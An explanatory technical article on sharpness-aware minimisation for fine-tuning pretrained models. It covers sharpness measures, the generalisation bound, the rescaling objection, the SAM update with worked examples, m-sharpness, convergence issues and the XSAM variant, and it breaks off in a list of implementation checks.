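# Sharpness-aware minimisation for fine-tuning pretrained models

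## Fine-tuning, loss and what sharpness means

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its errors on the training examples are small. SAM also requires the errors to stay small when the weights move a short distance in any direction. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced the method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), hoping that networks with such weights would do better on unseen data. They tried it both on networks trained from random weights and in fine-tuning, where training starts from a model already trained on a large dataset.

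### Many solutions, one training loss

Pretraining fits a model's weights on a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The loss on a single example is a number for how wrong the model's output is. For classifiers and language models it is usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Averaging over the $n$ training examples gives the training loss,

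$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;x_i,y_i),$$

where $w$ is the vector of all the weights and $(x_i,y_i)$ is an input with its correct output. What a user cares about is the average loss on new examples from the same source. Nobody can compute that exactly, so researchers keep some examples out of training and report the loss on those, the test loss. Test loss minus training loss is the generalisation gap.

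The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is the vector of the loss's slopes, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps the other way. At step $t$ it draws a small batch of examples, averages their gradients into $g_t$, and sets $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta g_t$, where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Fine-tuning of language models commonly uses AdamW instead, which keeps a running average $m_t$ of recent gradients and another, $v_t$, of their squares:

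$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\left(\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+c}+\lambda w_t\right).$$

The constant $c$ only prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ gives every weight its own step size, and the weight decay term $\lambda w_t$ pulls the weights gently towards zero. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) uses a typical recipe for BERT, an early pretrained language model: batches of 16, three passes over the data, $\lambda=0.01$, and a learning rate that climbs to $2\times10^{-5}$ over the first tenth of the steps and then falls to zero. SAM changes the gradient passed to SGD or AdamW, which still computes the update and is called the base optimiser.

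A model with hundreds of millions of weights and a few thousand training examples has far more unknowns than constraints. Many settings of the weights fit the examples almost perfectly, so the training loss cannot be used to choose between them. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) point out in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that modern networks can fit even randomly labelled data. A small training loss is therefore not by itself a sign that a model will do well on other data.

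Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Some runs failed outright, with vanishing gradients in the lower layers and a training loss that hardly moved. The other runs reached almost equal training losses, but their accuracy on held-out examples still varied a good deal. Small datasets explain only part of this. When the researchers cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each, many more runs failed, but almost all of these failures disappeared when they trained for as many steps as on the full data. The failures therefore came from too few training steps. Held-out performance stayed worse even with the extra steps, because the models had too few examples to learn from.

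Later work has found the same seed effect in other models, but with less control over its cause. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds per task. The standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 0.07 points on a large question-matching dataset to 18.22 points on a small test of whether one sentence entails another. They did not hold training loss equal, so the larger figure may well include failed runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) covers fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained matrices and trains small additions to them. When only the seed varied, the spread between runs was about twice the sampling error that people usually quote.

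So something other than training loss separates good solutions from bad ones. Sharpness is one candidate.

### Three measures of sharpness

Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly. The measure closest to SAM is the largest rise within a given distance:

$$S_\rho(w)=\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon)-L(w).$$

The perturbation $\epsilon$ is a vector temporarily added to the weights, and the radius $\rho$ is its maximum length. "Sharpness" without a qualifier means the largest increase in loss that such a perturbation can cause.

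The other two measures of sharpness come from the curvature of the loss. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the slope along each weight changes as any weight moves. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature along it. The first measure is the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}(H)$, which is the highest curvature in any direction. The second is the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

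A second-order Taylor expansion connects the three:

$$L(w+\epsilon)\approx L(w)+\nabla L(w)^\top\epsilon+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^\top H\epsilon.$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the quadratic term can raise the loss. Among perturbations of length at most $\rho$, that term is largest when $\epsilon$ has full length and lies along the top eigenvector of $H$, so the worst-case rise is $S_\rho\approx\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}(H)$. If the perturbation is instead independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight, the cross terms average out and the expected rise is $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$.

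The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian can give different answers about which of two minima is flatter. For example, in a hundred dimensions, a ravine might have curvature 10 in one direction and zero in the other ninety-nine, while a bowl has curvature 1 in all hundred. The bowl is flatter by largest eigenvalue (1 against 10), but the ravine is flatter by trace (10 against 100). A claim that a method "found a flatter minimum" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

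The expansion is accurate only for small radii. Away from a minimum, the gradient term dominates and the worst rise is roughly $\rho\|\nabla L(w)\|$, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) note in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. A fine-tuning run of three passes may well stop short of an exact minimum, in which case a measured rise in loss reflects both the slope and the curvature.

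### A worked example with two minima

For example, a model with a single weight $x$ might reach either of two minima. The training loss is $L=50x^2$ around the narrow minimum and $L=0.01+0.5x^2$ around the wide one, with $x$ measured from the bottom of each. With one weight, the Hessian is a single number, so its largest eigenvalue and its trace are equal.

| | Narrow minimum | Wide minimum |
|---|---|---|
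| Loss at the bottom | 0 | 0.01 |
| Second derivative | 100 | 1 |
| Worst loss within radius 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.01125 |
| Sharpness at radius 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.00125 |

Ordinary training favours the narrow minimum, where the loss is 0, over the wide one, where it is 0.01. Minimising the worst loss within a radius of 0.05 favours the wide minimum, because the narrow one's worst loss is about eleven times as high. The worst losses within radius $\rho$, $50\rho^2$ for the narrow minimum and $0.01+0.5\rho^2$ for the wide one, are equal at $\rho\approx0.0142$. Below that radius, the sharpness-aware criterion also selects the narrow minimum.

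The wide minimum can do better on new data because a different sample of examples puts the bottom of the loss curve in a slightly different place. If the test curve is the training curve moved sideways by 0.05, the weight found in training has a test loss of 0.125 at the narrow minimum and 0.01125 at the wide one. This is the intuition behind the whole approach, and it assumes that the test curve is shifted sideways. If the test curve were instead 0.02 higher than the training curve everywhere, the narrow minimum would still have the lower test loss.

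### The flat-minimum hypothesis

The idea that flat minima generalise better dates from the mid-1990s, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued for it from description length in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. At a flat minimum, the weights can be written with fewer digits than at a sharp one without the loss jumping, so the network takes fewer bits to describe. They argued that networks that are simpler in this sense overfit less. Their algorithm minimised training error together with the precision the weights required. In one test they trained ten pairs of small networks on 200 noisy examples, where the lowest achievable error rate was 9.27%. Ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while flat-minimum search ended at most 0.25 above it. Their later journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997), defined a flat minimum as a large connected region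 of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues applied the hypothesis to deep networks in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, five times each. Large batches gave worse test accuracy on all six. The clearest case was a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. Both versions reached 99.99% training accuracy, but the small-batch version scored 89.24% on the test set and the large-batch version 87.26%. Their sharpness measure, the largest relative rise in loss inside a small box around the weights, was about 9 for the small-batch network and 925 for the large-batch one. The loss rose steeply in only about 5% of the dimensions, so these minima looked more like the ravine than the bowl.

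The link between sharpness and test accuracy is a correlation produced by changing the batch size, which also changes other things. A larger batch means fewer updates in the same number of passes over the data. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the gap in test accuracy between small-batch and large-batch training to the number of updates, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) says that enough extra updates can remove it entirely. These findings don't refute the link between sharpness and test accuracy, but they do contradict the simple account in which large batches inevitably lead to sharp minima.

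Before 2020, researchers mostly measured sharpness after training. That year, Foret and colleagues made it part of the training objective, in a form that required little enough computation for large networks. They proposed minimising $\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon)$, the highest loss within distance $\rho$ of the weights $w$, plus ordinary weight decay.

### The generalisation bound and its limits

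The SAM paper supports this objective with a PAC-Bayes bound. Bounds of this family concern a random cloud of weights around the trained ones. They limit its average test loss by its average training loss plus a penalty, which grows with the cloud's distance from another cloud chosen before anyone looks at the training data. Informally, the SAM version is

$$L_{\text{test}}(w)\;\le\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon)\;+\;h\!\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho^2}\right),$$

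where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on new data and $h$ is an increasing function. It holds with high probability over the draw of the training set. A larger radius makes the first term worse and the second one better.

In the full theorem the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log\!\left(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho^2}\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log n}{k}}\Big)^{2}\right)+4\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\tilde O(1)}{n-1}},$$

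with $k$ the number of weights, $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails, and $\tilde O(1)$ a remainder that grows at most logarithmically. The $k$ matters a great deal. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, the proof shows that the bound is trivially true, and so empty, once $\|w\|^2$ exceeds $\rho^2(e^{4n/k}-1)$. Put in numbers of a fine-tuning kind: 100 million weights, 10,000 examples and a radius of 0.05. The bound is then empty as soon as the norm of the whole weight vector passes about 0.001. No useful pretrained model comes anywhere near that. Part of the trouble is that the proof measures distance from zero. Measuring it from the pretrained weights would suit fine-tuning better and would shrink the penalty, but $k$ would still be in it.

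Even a non-vacuous bound does not rank solutions. Two models can both satisfy it while the sharper one has the lower test loss, because the bound limits only how high each model's loss can be. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that VC-dimension, a classical measure of model capacity, also appears in generalisation bounds, yet in practice it typically correlates with generalisation in the wrong direction. The theorem also assumes that adding Gaussian noise to the weights does not lower the test loss, which is plausible at the end of training but not guaranteed elsewhere. It further assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it does not cover a fine-tuned model's performance on other tasks.

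The proof of SAM's generalisation bound controls the average loss under random noise and uses the worst-case loss only as an upper bound on that average. Wen and colleagues conclude that the theory, taken literally, supports minimising average sharpness, whereas SAM sets out to minimise worst-case sharpness. The bound is better read as motivation for SAM than as an explanation of its results.

### The rescaling objection

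Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the most serious conceptual objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, three years before SAM appeared. It concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number $\alpha$ also multiplies its output by $\alpha$. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by $\alpha$ and dividing those of the next layer by $\alpha$ therefore leaves the network's output the same for every input. This rescaling can change the network's sharpness without changing its test loss.

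A network with two positive weights, $a$ and $b$, shows that the loss can have different Hessians at weights that give the same function. Let the output be $b\cdot\max(0,ax)$, with one training example, $x=1$ with target 1, and loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. All positive $a$ and $b$ with $ab=1$ give the same function and zero loss. At these points, the Hessian has $b^2$ and $a^2$ on the diagonal and 1 off the diagonal.

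- At $a=b=1$ the largest eigenvalue and the trace are both 2. The worst loss within radius 0.1 is about 0.011.
- At $a=10$, $b=0.1$ both are 100.01. The worst loss within radius 0.1 is about 0.5, since a move of 0.1 is enough to wipe out $b$ or to double it.

Dinh and colleagues proved more generally that, for every minimum of such a network with a non-zero Hessian, there are other minima that compute the same function and have a largest Hessian eigenvalue as large as we like. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition also fails to distinguish these minima if flatness is measured by the volume of the connected region, because that volume is infinite around every non-degenerate minimum of these networks. The PAC-Bayes bound still holds for both the original minimum and a sharper equivalent, but it is much looser for the sharper one.

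Dinh and colleagues accepted that minima which generalise well tend to be flatter in practice, but argued that a definition of flatness has to take account of how the network is parametrised. The problem extends beyond ReLU networks to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In a transformer, you can multiply the query matrix of an attention layer by $\alpha$ and divide the key matrix by $\alpha$ without changing the model's output.

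Most replies to the paradox change how distance is measured. One scales the perturbation to the size of each weight. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix, which reflects how much the model's output probabilities change rather than how far its weights move. A better distance measure removes the paradox but doesn't make sharpness a good predictor of test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two, even after the adjustment.

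In fine-tuning, the objection probably applies less to comparisons of sharpness and more to SAM itself. Runs that start from the same checkpoint and take small steps keep nearly the same layer scales, so they are unlikely to produce twins as extreme as the pair above. But those scales also affect SAM when it uses a single fixed radius. The same perturbation is a large relative change to a layer with small weights and a negligible one to a layer with large weights, and the difference in scale may have nothing to do with the task.

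*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether lowering a quantity during training improves a model from whether that quantity predicts which of many finished models generalise best. The paper's example is the squared norm of the weights. Penalising it often helps, although rescaling can change it at will without changing the function the model computes. SAM could likewise improve a fine-tuned model even if sharpness turned out to predict generalisation poorly.

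## Computing one sharpness-aware update

A SAM step differs from an ordinary training step only in that the base optimiser uses a gradient computed at slightly perturbed weights. The data, learning-rate schedule and base optimiser can all stay the same. Each step requires a second gradient computation.

### From worst-case loss to a usable gradient

Leaving weight decay aside, SAM sets out to solve

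$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon).$$

Solving the inner maximisation exactly at every training step would require searching a ball with as many dimensions as the model has weights. Foret and colleagues replaced this search with two approximations.

They began by treating the loss inside the ball as a straight slope. With $g=\nabla L(w)$,

$$L(w+\epsilon)\approx L(w)+g^\top\epsilon .$$

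Only $g^\top\epsilon$ depends on the perturbation. Among vectors no longer than $\rho$, it is largest when $\epsilon$ has full length and points along the gradient:

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

The ascent step is the gradient rescaled to length $\rho$. Its length stays the same however small the gradient becomes, which is important late in training.

The loss to minimise is now $L(w+\hat\epsilon(w))$. Because $\hat\epsilon$ itself changes with $w$, the chain rule gives

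$$\nabla_w L(w+\hat\epsilon(w))=\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon)+\left(\frac{\partial\hat\epsilon}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon).$$

The product on the right contains the Hessian. Standard software can compute it without building the whole matrix, but at extra cost, so Foret and colleagues dropped it. What remains is the SAM gradient,

$$g_{\text{SAM}}=\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon).$$

A better reason than speed for dropping the Hessian term is that, by Danskin's theorem, it would be zero if $\hat\epsilon$ were the true worst perturbation. A small change in $w$ moves the worst perturbation along the surface of the ball, and the loss has zero slope along that surface at the worst point. The term appears only because $\hat\epsilon$ comes from a linear approximation of the loss, which misses the worst point.

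In pseudocode, one step looks like this:

```
batch  = next training batch
seed   = current random state
g      = gradient of loss(w, batch)
saved  = copy of w
w      = w + rho * g / (norm(g) + 1e-12)    # ascent step
reset the random state to seed
g_sam  = gradient of loss(w, batch)         # g is discarded
w      = saved
g_sam  = clip(g_sam), if the recipe clips gradients
w      = base_optimiser(w, g_sam)           # descent step
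```

`norm(g)` is the length of the gradient over all trainable weights together, not layer by layer. AdamW's running averages use only `g_sam`, and weight decay applies to the restored weights.

### A worked step

This example uses a loss with two weights, $L=\tfrac12(10a^2+b^2)$, which is ten times as curved along $a$ as along $b$. The weights start at $(0.3,\,1)$ with $\rho=0.05$, and the base optimiser is plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05. The gradient there is $(10a,\,b)=(3,1)$, of length 3.162.

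| | Steep weight $a$ | Shallow weight $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 1 |
| Gradient at the start | 3 | 1 |
| Perturbation | 0.0474 | 0.0158 |
| Gradient at the perturbed weights | 3.474 | 1.016 |
| After a plain step | 0.150 | 0.950 |
| After a SAM step | 0.126 | 0.949 |

The perturbation increases the gradient by 16% in the steep direction and 1.6% in the shallow one, so SAM changes the update most in the steep direction. The linear approximation also works well here, because the perturbation it gives raises the loss from 0.95 to 1.1195, and the maximum in the ball is 1.1196.

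This bowl has only one minimum, so it shows how SAM changes a step but not how SAM might lead to one minimum rather than another.

With AdamW, the same change in the gradient has a less direct effect, because AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent size. With the usual bias correction, the first AdamW step depends only on the gradient's signs. Since $(3,1)$ and $(3.474,1.016)$ have the same signs, SAM's first step would be identical to the plain one. Differences build up later, as the two gradients change by different proportions from step to step or disagree in sign.

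### A penalty on the gradient norm

Putting $\hat\epsilon$ into the straight-slope approximation gives another way to read the method:

$$L(w+\hat\epsilon)\approx L(w)+\rho\,\|g\|.$$

To first order in the radius $\rho$, SAM minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty $\rho\|g\|$ on the length of the gradient. The derivative of this penalty is $\rho Hg/\|g\|$, and expanding the SAM gradient gives the same extra term, $g_{\text{SAM}}\approx g+H\hat\epsilon=g+\rho Hg/\|g\|$. In the bowl, this term is $(0.474,\,0.016)$, exactly the difference between the two gradients in the table. SAM thus obtains the effect of the Hessian from gradients at two nearby points, without computing second derivatives.

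### Separate perturbations for parts of a batch

The derivation uses the loss over the whole training set, but in practice each step computes its perturbation from one batch, or from part of a batch when several devices share it. Foret and colleagues split each batch evenly among their devices, and each device computed its own perturbation and SAM gradient from its share. They then averaged only the gradients. This corresponds to a different objective, with a separate maximum for each group of $m$ examples, and they named the corresponding sharpness measure $m$-sharpness.

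Using separate perturbations changes the result because, in the gradient-norm form, they penalise the average of the groups' gradient lengths, which is zero only when every group is at a stationary point of its own loss. A shared perturbation penalises the length of the average gradient, which is also zero when the groups' gradients cancel.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, $a$, and one device holds an example with loss $5(a-0.1)^2$ while another holds one with loss $(a+0.5)^2$. At $a=0$ their gradients are $-1$ and $+1$. The average is zero, so with a shared perturbation the weight doesn't move. With separate perturbations of length 0.05, the first device evaluates its gradient at $-0.05$ and gets $-1.5$, while the second evaluates its gradient at $+0.05$ and gets $1.1$. The average is $-0.2$, so the descent step moves $a$ towards the minimum of the more sharply curved loss.

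Computing each perturbation on a smaller group of examples seems to improve generalisation. Foret and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a range of group sizes $m$, and smaller values tended to give lower test error. Across two public collections of trained models, they also found that $m$-sharpness tracked the generalisation gap more closely as $m$ fell. They advised users not to synchronise perturbations across cores. Their image fine-tuning runs used batches of 1,024 on 64 cores, which would leave 16 images per perturbation if each core computed its own.

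That arrangement makes $m$ an accident of the hardware. Behdin, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Deep Neural Network Generalization Using m-Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, made it a setting instead. Their method, mSAM, cuts each batch into shards on any number of devices and gives every shard its own perturbation. (Confusingly, their $m$ counts the shards, whereas in the SAM paper it is the number of examples in each.) They fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with 32 shards of 16 images, and RoBERTa-base with 8 shards of 4 texts, and averaged five runs of each:

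| Model and task | Ordinary | SAM | mSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 97.68 | 97.75 | 98.29 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 88.02 | 88.75 | 89.00 |
| RoBERTa, grammaticality (CoLA) | 63.66 | 64.30 | 64.57 |
| RoBERTa, paraphrase (MRPC) | 89.79 | 90.37 | 90.92 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment (SST-2) | 94.27 | 95.21 | 95.38 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.70 | 92.13 | 92.18 |

The CoLA figures are correlations times 100, and the rest are accuracies. mSAM is ahead in every row, but often by very little. Its lead over SAM on CoLA is 0.27, against a standard deviation between runs of 0.66. The leads on CIFAR-10 and MRPC are several times the standard deviation. Behdin and colleagues chose the radius for SAM and reused it for mSAM, so if anything the comparison favours SAM. In separate tests on two convolutional networks, accuracy rose with the number of shards up to about 32 (16 images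 per shard), then levelled off or fell. A very small shard probably gives too noisy an estimate of the direction in which the loss rises.

### Which sharpness the update lowers

The gradient-norm penalty is zero at every minimum, flat or sharp, so the preference for flat minima must come from smaller terms, of order $\rho^2$. Wen and colleagues found that the effect of these terms depends on the batch size.

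When a network has more weights than constraints, the minima of its loss can form a continuous valley floor. Minimising the one-step loss $L(w+\rho g/\|g\|)$ exactly would then lead to the minimum whose smallest non-zero Hessian eigenvalue is lowest, regardless of its largest eigenvalue. This is because an exact minimiser can sit just off the valley floor, where the gradient points along the direction with the smallest non-zero curvature, so the ascent step raises the loss as little as possible.

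SAM does not do this, because it leaves out the Hessian term. With the full training set as the batch, the weights first fall to the valley floor much as in ordinary training. The gradient then lines up with the top eigenvector of the Hessian and the weights hop from side to side across the valley. Each hop also shifts them slightly along the floor, by about

$$-\frac{\eta\rho^2}{2}\,\nabla\lambda_{\max}(H),$$

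where the gradient is taken along the floor. Full-batch SAM therefore lowers the largest eigenvalue, which is what the original objective asks for. Each of the two approximations is misleading on its own, and their errors happen to cancel.

The two-weight network with output $ab$, whose perfect fits all satisfy $ab=1$, shows the drift. Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, plotted training paths on $(xy-1)^2$, which is the same loss up to a factor. Gradient descent stopped at a nearby point on the curve of minima. SAM reached the curve and then travelled along it towards $(1,1)$, the flattest point. SAM keeps drifting because it rescales the perturbation to a fixed length. A version that skips the division by $\|g\|$ stopped early, like gradient descent, because its perturbation shrinks with the gradient.

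Wen and colleagues proved that SAM with a batch of one example lowers the Hessian's trace instead. If the model fits an example perfectly, that example's Hessian has just one non-zero eigenvalue, so its largest eigenvalue equals its trace. Lowering the average of these largest eigenvalues across examples therefore lowers the trace of the full Hessian. This is arguably more useful, since SAM's generalisation bound depends on average rather than worst-case sharpness, and it fits the finding that smaller groups give better generalisation.

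These theorems assume conditions that differ from those of a typical fine-tuning run. The usual batch of 16 or 32 lies between the two cases, and Wen and colleagues left intermediate sizes open because no single gradient can align with the top eigenvectors of all examples when those eigenvectors differ. The proofs also assume a tiny radius and learning rate, and leave out momentum and weight decay. The drift takes on the order of $1/(\eta\rho^2)$ steps, which is 25,000 for the learning rate of 0.016 and radius of 0.05 that Foret and colleagues used to fine-tune image models. They ran 5,000 steps. Their momentum of 0.9 raises the effective learning rate about tenfold, which would reduce the estimate to 2,500, so it is unclear whether the drift had time to matter.

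Cross-entropy raises a further difficulty because the valley-floor theory needs minima at finite weights. With ordinary one-answer labels, the minimum of cross-entropy lies at infinity, since the model can always become a little more confident. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied this kind of loss in very simple networks that multiply the input coordinates by layers of weights. With one layer, SAM and gradient descent end up at the same classifier, but with two, SAM relies on the weaker input features first and shifts to the stronger ones later. Moon and colleagues attribute this effect to the division by $\|g\|$. If SAM eventually drives the loss to zero, it still reaches the same solution as gradient descent. A short fine-tuning run stops well before that point, so the order in which features come in could matter more than the final solution, though a two-layer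 toy network is weak evidence about transformers.

Networks trained with SAM do have lower measured curvature. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. For a similar network on CIFAR-100, Behdin and colleagues measured 92 after ordinary training, 30 after SAM and 17 after mSAM. It is unclear from these figures whether small groups act mainly on the trace, because lowering the trace tends to lower the largest eigenvalue too.

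### Better approximations do not reliably help

Foret and colleagues tried restoring the dropped Hessian term while training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The gradients with and without the term pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training but diverged near convergence, and the version with the term ended with higher test error. If SAM worked by lowering the worst-case loss, the more exact calculation should have done better, and Foret and colleagues had no explanation for why it didn't. The late divergence is consistent with the algebra, since the dropped term grows in proportion to $1/\|g\|$ as the gradient shrinks. One experiment on one network is weak evidence for a general rule, but it gives no sign that omitting the term increases test error.

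They also tried several ascent steps instead of one. Near convergence, five steps reached a loss about 3% higher than one step did. Over 20 runs, test error on CIFAR-10 was 2.77% with either one step or five. On CIFAR-100, five steps lowered it from 16.72% to 16.60%, a small but statistically significant gain.

In *1st-Order Magic*, Tiwary and Aananth (2024) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and measured the sharpness of every trained network in the same way. Accuracy again hardly changed, staying between 97.3% and 97.4% for one to five steps. Measured sharpness was about twice as high with several steps as with one, though the error ranges nearly touch or overlap. The accuracies show neither harm nor benefit from the extra steps, although the abstract describes more precise approximations as harmful to generalisation.

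They then tried a random perturbation of the same length. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.9%, compared with 96.5% for SGD and 97.3% for SAM. On CIFAR-100 it was 82.3%, compared with 81.2% for SGD and 83.5% for SAM. The SGD and SAM figures come from the original SAM paper rather than from runs with the same code, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Foret and colleagues had also found that random perturbations worked less well than gradient-based ones. Part of SAM's benefit may come from evaluating the gradient away from the current weights in any direction, and the rest from choosing the uphill direction.

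### What a constant radius does to convergence

Because the perturbation keeps its full length near a minimum, SAM does not settle there as gradient descent does. In the bowl above, it ends up jumping between $a=+0.0167$ and $a=-0.0167$ with $b$ at zero. From $a=0.0167$, the ascent step leads to $a=0.0667$, where the gradient is $0.667$, so an update with a learning rate of 0.05 changes $a$ by $-0.0333$. For a quadratic loss, Wen and colleagues give the distance from the minimum as $\eta\rho\lambda_{\max}/(2-\eta\lambda_{\max})$.

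Si and Yun explain such behaviour with a "virtual loss", a function on which ordinary gradient descent would make the same moves as SAM. For $f=\tfrac12x^2$ it is $\tfrac12(|x|+\rho)^2$. Its slope jumps from $-\rho$ to $+\rho$ at zero, so a fixed step size always overshoots, though smaller steps reduce the overshoot. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, they proved that full-batch SAM reaches the minimum if longer runs use smaller step sizes. The remaining error then falls roughly as $1/T^2$ over $T$ steps, whereas gradient descent converges exponentially fast.

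For losses that are not convex, the guarantee is weaker:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac1T\right)+\beta^2\rho^2,$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change. The last term does not shrink with more training. Si and Yun showed that no proof can remove it, by constructing a loss on which SAM stops at a distance proportional to $\rho$ from any stationary point. That loss is a sine wave with a wavelength of $1.2\rho$, so the ascent step carries the weights most of the way over a wave. The trouble arises when the loss varies over distances shorter than the radius.

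Random batches make convergence worse. Even on strongly convex losses, SAM with a constant radius can stall at an excess loss proportional to $\rho^2$. On losses that are convex but not strongly convex, it can get stuck at an arbitrarily high loss if it starts in the wrong interval. Si and Yun constructed these worst cases from single-example losses that curve downwards in places, and they do not show that real fine-tuning runs stall. They do show that the guarantees from earlier convergence proofs do not apply here, because those proofs assumed a shrinking radius or left out the division by $\|g\|$. A training loss that levels off slightly above the base optimiser's is normal for SAM and not necessarily a bug.

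### A revised update from 2026

In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Chen and Zhou (2026) start from the odd fact that SAM computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another. They say it is a misunderstanding to think this must lower the highest nearby loss. Danskin's theorem justifies the update if the gradient is taken at the true highest-loss point, so their objection applies only to the extent that the ascent step misses that point.

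Their own explanation is that, seen from the current weights, the SAM gradient usually points closer to the worst nearby point than the ordinary gradient does, so stepping against it leads more directly away from high loss. For losses that are close to quadratic and curve upwards in every direction, they proved that beyond some distance the loss is higher along the SAM gradient than along the ordinary one. In the bowl that distance is about 0.023, and at the full radius of 0.05 the SAM gradient's direction leads almost exactly to the worst point in the ball. But plots of the loss around real networks in training showed that the SAM gradient often pointed well away from the worst nearby point, by an amount that varied during the run. With several ascent steps the direction could be even less accurate, because the path curves and the last gradient on it may point in an irrelevant direction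 when moved back to the start.

Their method, XSAM, searches for the direction instead. Let $v_0$ be the unit vector from the current weights to the ascent point, $v_1$ the unit vector along the SAM gradient, and $\psi$ the angle between them. In the plane of these two vectors, let $u$ be the unit vector at right angles to $v_0$, on the same side as $v_1$. The candidates are $v_0$ turned towards $v_1$ by a multiple $\alpha$ of that angle:

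$$v(\alpha)=\cos(\alpha\psi)\,v_0+\sin(\alpha\psi)\,u .$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the ascent direction, $\alpha=1$ gives SAM, and larger values turn further the same way. XSAM tries 20 to 40 values of $\alpha$, usually up to 2 or 4, and picks the $\alpha^*$ with the highest loss at a distance $\rho_m$ from the current weights. It then updates

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\|g_{\text{SAM}}\|\,v(\alpha^*).$$

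Since the best $\alpha$ changed slowly in their runs, Chen and Zhou repeated the search only once per pass over the data, which added at most about 2.5% to the computation.

XSAM was more accurate than SAM in all nine combinations of three convolutional networks and three image datasets, by 0.15 to 1.0 percentage points. Replacing SAM with XSAM also raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 77.04% to 77.22%. It raised a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 67.80% to 68.32%, and a German–English translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 35.30 to 35.63. With four ascent steps instead of one, SAM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.93% to 80.65%, while XSAM's stayed about level, at 81.27% and 81.37%.

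The gains are consistent but mostly much smaller than those of SAM over SGD in the same tests. XSAM also adds a setting to tune, the search distance $\rho_m$, which for one network ranged from 0.30 to 1.20 depending on the dataset, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for $\rho$. The results suggest that extra ascent steps helped so little in earlier work because the gradient at the higher point they reach may no longer point the right way from the current weights. None of the main tests fine-tuned a pretrained model. A fine-tuning run of three passes would update $\alpha$ only three times, and it is unknown whether $\alpha$ is stable enough for that. For now, standard SAM is still the sensible default for fine-tuning, though XSAM is worth trying.

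### Implementation errors

Most mistakes in a SAM implementation do not crash the run. They produce a model that trains more or less normally and scores about as well as the baseline, which is easy to mistake for a negative result. Three cheap tests, run on a single batch, catch most of them:

- Set the learning rate to zero. After a full step the weights should match the originals bit for bit.
- Set the radius to zero. The two gradients should agree, apart from the small numerical noise that some hardware produces.
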